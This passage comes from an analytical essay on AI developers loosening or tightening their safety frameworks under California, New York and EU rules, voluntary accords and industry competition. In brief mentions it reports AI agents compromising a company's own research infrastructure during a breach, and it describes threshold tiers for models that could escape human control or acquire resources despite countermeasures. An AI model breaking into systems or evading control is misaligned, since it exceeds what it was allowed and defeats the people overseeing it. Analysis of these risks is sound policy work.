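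Rivals' conduct probably made all of these decisions easier. OpenAI disclosed its training pause on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed its own two weeks later, after similar failures. By November both were publicly calling for the industry to slow down. A company loses little ground by pausing while its closest competitor is also paused, so the events of 2026 don't show what either would do if the other kept developing at full speed.

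## Laws and agreements that limit how companies rewrite their commitments

Until 2026, an American company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. On 1 January 2026, California made it illegal for the largest developers to ignore their frameworks, and New York will do the same a year later. The European Union has had rules for advanced models since August 2025. These laws mostly regulate how a company announces and explains changes to its framework, and none expressly forbids weakening it.

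### What the laws require

The main duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, risks from internal use, and revisions to the framework itself.

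The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. As DLA Piper (2025) points out, the law doesn't define "material modification", so the developer initially decides whether an edit needs explaining.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An Assembly committee had also considered a version that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The final law requires no such audits, so the attorney general will depend heavily on employees to report violations. The law protects the staff responsible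 for catastrophic risk from retaliation if they do.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. An office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, which could define a material change. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size.

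In Europe, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detailed rules on how companies may revise their commitments. The experts who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but those that sign the Code accept its rules on revision.

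| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Content of the framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | How it "handles" the same subjects, "in detail" | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, and safeguards for each tier |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
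| Explaining a change | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Same | Record how and why in a changelog for every update, and give the regulator the unredacted text within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban on weakening | No | No | No, but the framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art" |

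The Commission's enforcement powers include demanding access to a model and recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

### How much room to weaken is left

Neither American law sets a standard for the justification a company must give for a change. A company could write that it had dropped a safeguard because its rivals had none, and this would satisfy the rule as long as it was true. But the rule makes it harder to remove something without explanation. Anthropic gave no reason when it dropped cyber operations and nuclear weapons from its RSP in February 2026, and a regulator could have objected if that policy had been the company's legal framework.

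SB 53's 30-day publication deadline also runs from the date of the change, so a company could release a model under the new terms before the public learns of them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. If SB 53 had applied to that edit, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to publish it, three weeks after the release. Anthropic's own amendment rule is stricter, since it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

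Europe's state-of-the-art requirement comes closest to forbidding companies from weakening their commitments. A signatory that removed a protection its competitors still used would have trouble arguing that its framework was state of the art. The requirement also tends to push companies to strengthen their protections, since each improvement by one developer can raise what the Commission expects of the rest. It would be less effective if all the leading companies dropped the same protection at about the same time, although the Commission could argue that the abandoned method was still the best available.

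SB 53 also limits one argument from marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model these companies build. Information available only from a rival's chatbot therefore isn't excluded, and the footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy treated it the same way. However, the law doesn't specify how strong safeguards against catastrophic risk must be, so a company could probably still put a competitor clause in the framework the law requires.

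The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 therefore does not restore the deleted bans on military and surveillance uses, at least when the customer is a US agency acting lawfully.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code.

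Anthropic's legally required document covers more dangers than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic must still manage both risks, even if the RSP omits them.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its safeguards and follow that description, but not to pause when the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its promise to pause without amending the framework it publishes under the law.

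OpenAI's legal framework similarly covers only part of its Preparedness Framework. It has three tiers for cyber and biological capabilities, and the upper two largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model without more safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. But the legal framework doesn't include the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt further development of a Critical model, so OpenAI could delete that instruction in its promised rewrite without changing the legal document.

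The strictest promises are therefore in the documents that are easiest to change. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and a company has an obvious reason to keep such practices out of a text that a prosecutor can enforce. This isn't necessarily bad, because companies might make fewer ambitious promises if the law applied to all of them. The legal framework still limits how far a company can weaken its voluntary one, but it is considerably less strict.

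SB 53 also places some limits on the voluntary documents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that said it was following its voluntary framework while ignoring it could break this rule. The law also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP and the Preparedness Framework arguably fit that definition. A court might have to decide whether a company can choose which of its two documents counts as its framework.

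### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. This is close to the persuasion category that the company dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the category returned because of the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess it.

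OpenAI has committed to much less for manipulation than for the other risks. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It also thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than tests before release, which is close to its position when it dropped persuasion.

This argument has some merit, because an influence operation needs fake accounts and distribution as well as a persuasive model, and OpenAI can see suspicious accounts only once people are using its products. But experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is in conversation, and OpenAI could run similar tests before a release. Without a threshold, no result would require it to act. European law has restored the risk category, but not a commitment to take specific action if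 a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's legal framework brings back loss of control and defines it more firmly than the Preparedness Framework, which treats autonomous replication as a research category with no threshold. The legal framework describes three tiers of models that could escape human control, and the highest includes the ability to acquire resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory too, but it describes what would count as crossing them.

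### OpenAI's request to California

SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. Most incidents that a developer must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so.

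OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and improve security throughout development. OpenAI defines such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition wouldn't cover the part of an episode in which OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure.

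OpenAI had announced strict monitoring three days before the request and would gain if its competitors had to pay for the same. This self-interest is no reason to reject the request, since a statute would stop OpenAI from dropping its own monitoring rules at will. OpenAI didn't ask for limits on how developers revise their frameworks.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

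### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, bring in independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress.

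Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) more favourably described the agreement as a path towards a standard for self-regulation that still left questions open.

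The September text had no dates. The companies agreed to some in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have independent directors check compliance |

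The accord's provision for an outside auditor is its most useful part, because Anthropic's RSP requires outside review only in narrow cases and the accord has no such limit. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also sets its own "minimum internal standards," so the companies share a timetable more than a set of rules, and one company's minimum may be far below another's.

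### Proposals for joint limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more ambitious agreement, in which AI companies would set limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the companies would revise the limits over time. No company could rewrite this if-then commitment alone. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

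A joint limit needs a measure that every company interprets the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next in a test text, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreement would set a minimum score that no model may go below without the required safeguards.

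This would avoid much of the argument over words such as "significant" and "meaningful" in today's thresholds. It would also give early warning, because companies can measure perplexity during pretraining.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Both companies also partly paused this stage of training in the summer of 2026 because they considered it risky. A perplexity limit might work alongside other measures, but would be a poor threshold by itself. By early December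 the companies had exchanged proposals and data but had not agreed on any limit.

### Whether shared rules remove the reason to weaken

A rule that binds every company should remove the excuse that rivals would overtake a careful company. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model supports this only for a certain kind of rule.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader in that model chooses a safety level of only 0.4, because at any higher level the runner-up would cut its own safety to overtake it. If a regulator forbids levels below 0.5, the runner-up can't overtake a leader at 0.7, because it would have to go below 0.5 to do so. The leader can therefore raise its safety to about 0.7, well above the legal minimum, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%.

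If the law instead only requires each team to follow its own framework, the runner-up can weaken that framework and undercut the leader as before, and the leader goes back to 0.4. The American laws are mainly of this kind, so they are unlikely to remove much competitive pressure. The EU's state-of-the-art requirement is closer to a real minimum, if the Commission enforces it.

A shared rule can also shift the pressure to cut corners from AI companies to the evaluators who check their models. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how independent evaluators would check AI companies' models under the bill. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with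 the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, which might include the duty to justify changes to a framework. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A single federal rule would be fairer to competitors than differing state rules, but if it is weaker than the laws it replaces, companies would be freer to revise their commitments.

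### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic faced no legal consequences when it missed a testing deadline by three days in 2024. If a company put the same deadline in its framework under SB 53, missing it would be a violation, and the law's good-faith exception wouldn't apply because it covers only misleading statements. A competitor that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" could take the same three extra days without breaking the law.

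OpenAI's legal framework has some of the vague language this objection predicts. It says that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, that it implements "appropriate" safeguards, and that several of its risk tiers may change substantially. But lawyers would recommend such wording under almost any law, and the Preparedness Framework was already vague in places before SB 53 existed. Stronger evidence for the objection is that OpenAI left its firmest promise, the halt at Critical, out of the legal text.

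A $1 million fine won't push a company with billions in revenue to keep a promise, and it shouldn't push the company to make its promises vaguer either. Publicity and a lawsuit by the state would probably hurt the company more. If lawmakers raised the fines without also specifying what a framework must contain, companies would have more reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

New York and the EU partly address this by regulating what the frameworks contain. In New York, a framework that lacks detail is itself a violation. Under the EU Code, a company must define its criteria for acceptable risk and say what safeguards each of its tiers requires. Its regular assessment must also list and explain any cases in which it didn't follow the framework. The objection is strongest in California, which requires a company only to describe its approach.

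A company can't escape liability for harm by rewording its safety framework. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a computer fraud law over the Hugging Face breach. She also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only robust liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself will reduce the risks. But liability usually comes after the damage, and a fine or court award is little use after the kind of catastrophe these frameworks are supposed to prevent.

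## Measuring the overall direction of change

AI companies have loosened some commitments and tightened others, often in the same document, so whether commitments have weakened overall depends on how one adds up the changes. Most published scores grade each framework on a single date, so they can't show whether it has become stronger or weaker. A few researchers compare versions of a framework or repeat the same grading later, and the best known of these efforts reached public radio listeners in July 2026.

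### The July 2026 review

On 7 July, WBUR's radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The story was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. They also sent each company a survey, and five responded.

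Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Each graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

No company scored above a C+. The institute's main finding about change over time was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, because the institute quotes the 2023 promise next to the 2026 text that dropped it. OpenAI has weakened its pledge but not voided it, since its framework still requires a halt at the Critical level.

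This finding covers only one kind of clause, but the radio headline presented it as a claim about safety commitments in general and implied that self-regulation was the cause. The institute had no comparison group of regulated companies to support that causal claim. "Quietly" is also wrong for Anthropic, which announced its rewrite and gave reasons. The institute's own summary overstates the findings slightly. It says "reviewers" argued that the retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute the remark to one reviewer, who was talking about Anthropic.

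The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. These are good reasons to doubt how high or low the grades are, but they matter less for whether grades are rising or falling, because a strict panel should be about equally strict each time.

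### Grades from one edition to the next

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies roughly every six months, so the grades in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) can be compared with earlier ones. In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-. Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C and xAI from D+ to D, while OpenAI stayed at C+.

Anthropic's grade rose after the revision that withdrew its promise to pause, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company was to restore that promise. The reviewers had praised the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. A company can do well on all of these without committing to hold back a model.

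Grades can also change when a company's framework does not. Both panels graded the same xAI framework, from August 2025, and the same OpenAI framework, from April 2025, yet xAI's score fell by about 0.3 on the institute's numerical scale. Alibaba Cloud had no framework in either edition, but it rose from F to D-, a gain of about 0.7, apparently because reviewers gave it credit for having a safety team. Anthropic's rise of about 0.4 and Google DeepMind's fall of about 0.3 are no larger than these changes, so neither is good evidence that a framework got better or worse.

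The overall scores are no more helpful. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 that winter and 2.66 in summer 2026, so its score barely changed during a period that included the biggest rewrite in its policy's history. OpenAI slipped from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The newest edition is also harder to compare with earlier ones because it has two extra indicators and a new panel member.

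Other projects come closer to comparing texts. SaferAI, whose indicators the institute borrowed, keeps its own ratings of frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework clause by clause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each policy contains, and found capability thresholds in nine policies, including Anthropic's. It covers the policies at one point in time, and repeating it would miss most weakening, because a policy with a much higher threshold still has a threshold. Trackers such as the Midas Project's look for edits that companies never announce. They can show that a text changed, and roughly when, but someone still has to judge whether the edit weakened a commitment.

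### Coding the revisions

A simple way to compare versions is to ask five questions about each revision:

- Triggers: do requirements now begin at a lower level of capability, or only at a higher one?
- Safeguards: must the company do more once a requirement applies, including stopping if it isn't ready?
- Risks covered: does the framework apply to more kinds of danger or fewer?
- Limits on discretion: does the company have less room to interpret, adjust or escape its own rules?
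- Disclosure: must it tell outsiders more?

"Up" always means tighter commitments, so a company that gains discretion gets a "down" in the fourth column. Each edit counts in only one column. An asterisk means that some edits tightened commitments and others loosened them, with no clear overall direction.

In April 2026, Meta published a second version of its framework, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version added loss of control to the risks Meta covers and promised a report on each frontier release, but weakened Meta's pledge to pause. A model can now also count as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework the same month, with a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

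| Revision | Triggers | Safeguards | Risks covered | Limits on discretion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Unchanged* | Down | Unchanged* | Down | Unchanged |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged | Down | Unchanged |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Down | Down | Unchanged* | Down | Up |
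| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up | Unchanged* |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Unchanged* | Up | Down | Down | Up |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Unchanged | Up | Up | Down | Up |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Unchanged | Up | Up | Down | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged* | Unchanged |
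| Meta 2, April 2026 | Up | Down | Up | Unchanged | Up |
| xAI, August 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |

xAI's row is empty because its August 2025 framework followed only a draft, so it replaced no commitment that was already in force.

The ten scored revisions produce 14 ups, 13 downs and 23 unchanged entries. Overall, that is roughly a draw, and changing one entry could put the downs ahead. OpenAI gets an "up" for safeguards because it added duties to guard against misaligned models. Its vaguer standard for releasing a protected model counts under discretion. A coder who put that standard under safeguards instead could reasonably change the "up" to a "down", making the totals 13 ups and 14 downs.

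The individual columns are more informative than the total. Companies strengthened their disclosure commitments four times and never weakened them. Seven changes affected discretion, and six of those gave the company more of it. The changes to safeguards are nearly balanced, with three strengthened and four weakened, but two of the four involved the pause pledges that the institute's reviewers complained about. Companies therefore owe the public more explanation than they did in 2023, but also have more freedom over what they do. Whether their commitments are weaker on balance depends on how much an explanation is worth compared with a duty to stop, and it isn't worth much in a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented.

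### Why the totals mislead

The count gives every edit the same weight. Anthropic gets one "down" for safeguards in version 2.2, which excluded more insiders from its security standard, and one in version 3.0, which dropped both the promise to pause and the commitment to SL4 security. The count also depends on how versions are grouped. If Anthropic's four small revisions of 2026 were scored separately, the two increases to its AI research threshold would count as two weakenings.

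Weighting the edits would help, but only if people could agree on the weights. One option is to weight each edit by how many past decisions it would have changed. Removing a duty that no model has yet triggered would then count for almost nothing, even though that duty may be the most important in the document.

A company's starting point also affects the count. Anthropic accounts for 8 of the 13 downs and only 3 of the 14 ups. It wrote the first framework and made some of the strictest promises, so it had more to withdraw than companies that promised little. It also publishes a fuller record of its changes than its competitors, which makes its weakenings easier to find. xAI has no downs in this count, but that doesn't mean its framework is the most reliable.

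A more detailed framework does not necessarily constrain a company more. A framework that grows from ten pages to forty usually describes more tests, committees and threat models, so a grader with a checklist will find more items to mark as present. But it can still leave every decision to the company's chief executive. Google DeepMind's framework became fuller in several respects between versions 2.0 and 3.1. However, the institute points out that version 2.0 named councils that could approve the company's response when a model reached a critical level, while version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

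A company can disclose more while committing to less, as Anthropic did in version 3.0. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what companies are already expected to report under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. If so, part of the new disclosure would probably have happened anyway, though the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish all of it.

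The five questions also don't cover how far ahead a framework specifies safeguards. Anthropic's old policy specified them for two levels beyond its current models, while the new one specifies them only for the next level. Anthropic kept its existing protections, so a measure of the safeguards required today would show no change.

Finally, companies can change what they do without editing their safety frameworks. The table covers only the texts of frameworks, and the July index uses evidence only up to early June, so neither includes the pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. A table ending in July would give the opposite impression of these two companies from a news summary starting in August.

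Companies can also fall short of their written commitments in practice. Researchers led by Stephen Casper tried to measure one part of this gap in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 179 findings showed a significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no public record that the company had both credited the finding and responded with a specific and proportionate measure, such as a model change or an access restriction.

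That figure is an upper limit on how often companies ignored outsiders, since a company may fix a problem without announcing it or saying who found it. It also pools more than three years of findings, so it can't show whether conduct got better or worse, though splitting the data by year could. If the share of findings with a public response fell while frameworks promised more disclosure, that would be better evidence of weakening than any count of clauses.

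### Separating competition from other causes

Even a perfect count of the revisions that weakened safety commitments wouldn't show that competition caused them. The obvious test is whether these revisions cluster soon after rivals' releases, as they should if companies loosen their frameworks because rivals are catching up.

This test becomes less powerful as releases become more frequent. If rivals release six major models a year at random times, an unrelated revision has a 21% chance of falling within two weeks after a release. With twenty releases a year, the chance is 54%. If at least five of ten weakening revisions fell within that window, the result would be hard to attribute to chance at six releases a year (a probability of about 4%). At twenty releases a year, at least nine of the ten would have to fall within it.

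The publication date may also be the wrong one to use. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite a year before it came out, so what rivals released in February 2026 can't have prompted the idea, though it might have affected the final decision. A researcher would need to know when the company started drafting and what it discussed at the time. Emails and board papers would show this, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court case or a whistleblower makes them public.

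A revision just before a company's own launch, such as Anthropic's version 2.2, is evidence of pressure to ship but doesn't show where the pressure came from. Investors, customers and a wish to keep to a schedule can all push a company to release on time, even without a close rival.

Comparing risk categories within one company would better test whether competition drives its changes. If a rival releases a model with dangerous biology skills but ordinary hacking skills, competition should lead the company to loosen its biology safeguards but not its cybersecurity safeguards. A change in the company's general attitude to regulation or risk would more likely affect both. OpenAI's competitor clause applies to each risk category separately, so if OpenAI invokes it, the announcement would be a clear example.

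Companies under less competitive pressure could serve as a comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA also have safety frameworks, but a rival's new frontier model probably threatens their main businesses less than it threatens OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If all five companies made the same edits at about the same time, a shared cause such as new research or new laws would be more likely than competition.

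New regulation is the most serious alternative explanation. The institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which fits the rise in disclosure. Regulation might also explain some of the added discretion, but it can't easily explain most of it, because four of the six revisions that added discretion came before either the EU's or California's rules took effect. Companies could have been preparing for these rules, but when OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own safeguards conditional, they wrote about other developers' safeguards, not legal risk.

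If a company loosened a commitment because its rivals were careless, it should be willing to restore that commitment when they become more cautious. By early December both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down, but neither had written a stronger duty to pause into its framework. These documents take so long to revise that a few months is too short to conclude much. But if both companies keep pausing when they think it necessary and still leave the duty out of their next versions, a wish to keep the decision for themselves will be a more convincing explanation than fear of being overtaken.

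## Telling a ceremonial commitment from an honestly updated one

A company that weakens a safety rule may have kept the rule only for appearance, or it may have learned that the rule was a bad one. The change looks the same to outsiders in either case. Sociologists have explained how organisations come to keep rules for appearance without anyone lying. Economists have described a third possibility, in which the company meant its promise but nothing bound it to keep the promise once doing so became a disadvantage.

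### Rules kept for appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many formal rules that barely affect their daily work because society expects certain offices, policies and procedures. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Because the procedures often get in the way, the organisation lets its actual work diverge from its formal rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, leave staff to solve practical problems informally, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates.

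Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the results. Results are particularly hard to judge for catastrophic risk, because a safeguard that prevents a disaster leaves nothing to see. A framework that works can therefore look the same for years as one that does nothing.

An organisation's commitment can be ceremonial even if its staff sincerely believe in it. Meyer and Rowan write that the good faith of people in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may even get the best work out of them. So even if Anthropic's staff believed in the promise to pause, their belief doesn't show that the promise would have changed a decision.

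Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises two of her papers, lists three features of a law that let organisations decide what it requires: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers set up offices and grievance procedures and treated these as compliance. Edelman and two co-authors found that employers saw grievance procedures as protection against liability, however little they did to reduce discrimination. Some courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of a reasonable effort.

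Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* makes a similar complaint about American law more generally. In many fields, the law reduces or removes an organisation's liability if it has "effective" internal compliance structures, despite little evidence that such structures deter misconduct.

California's SB 53 has all three features Edelman identified. It leaves "material modification" undefined, mostly regulates documents and procedures, and carries small fines. If courts came to accept a well-kept safety framework as proof of reasonable care, a company would benefit from having one even if the framework never affected a release. The employers Edelman studied were reacting to a law, but AI companies wrote their frameworks before lawmakers copied the form, so the first frameworks can't have been a response to this kind of legal risk.

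Critics of AI companies usually call ceremonial commitments ethics washing. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, adds that incentives and hierarchy can sideline ethical concerns without anyone ordering it.

### Promises that were sincere when made

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government doesn't want anyone to build. The government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But if people build there anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best choice, and everyone knows this in advance. So people build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

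In economics, time inconsistency arises when the best plan today includes an action that will no longer be best when the time comes, because people will have already responded to the plan. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that the problem can arise even when the government and citizens have no conflict of interest and there are no unforeseen shocks.

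A promise to pause has the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise earns a company trust worth 10, in the form of recruits, goodwill and milder criticism, and that the company would lose 6 by pausing. If it could bind itself, it would make the promise and come out 4 ahead. But by the time it has to pause, the recruits have joined and the critics have already held back. It would now lose 6 by pausing but only 2, in reputation, by breaking the promise, so it doesn't pause. If people had foreseen this, they wouldn't have trusted the promise, and the company would have gained nothing instead of 4.

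The company in this example made what might be called an unheld promise. It wanted to be bound by its commitment and would have been better off if it had been. The commitment wasn't ceremonial, because the company never lied about it and wanted it to affect its decisions. The change wasn't a legitimate update either, because the company had learned nothing new about the risk or the safeguards.

Kydland and Prescott don't object to conditional promises. A plan can depend on events that everyone can observe, so a company that promises to relax its safeguards if a careless rival catches up keeps its word if it relaxes them when that happens. Anthropic's policy had such a clause, but the company rewrote the policy instead of using it.

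Their remedy is to take away discretion, and they say this isn't because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They want simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, this line of research lies behind the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s.

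AI companies have almost nothing comparable. Anthropic can change its policy and apply the change on the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive can approve an amendment. A two-year wait would be far too long for a field in which a threshold can be out of date within months. But a 90-day wait only for changes that weaken a policy would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before the standard first applied.

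### How much a weakening proves

A revision is evidence about the kind of commitment a company had, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates from data. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a commitment was ceremonial or sincere, and thinks a company would eventually weaken 80% of ceremonial commitments and 50% of sincere ones. After seeing a weakening, the probability that the commitment was ceremonial is

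0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62.

That is a small change from 50%, because honest companies also loosen rules that turn out badly. Suppose instead that the company weakened the rule without explanation just before it would have applied, and that this happens to 40% of ceremonial commitments and 5% of sincere ones. The probability that the commitment was ceremonial then rises from 50% to 89%.

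| What the observer sees | Chance if ceremonial | Chance if sincere | Probability of ceremony afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakening, with no further details | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| An unexplained weakening just before the rule applies | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Any other weakening | 40% | 45% | 47% |
| No weakening | 20% | 50% | 29% |

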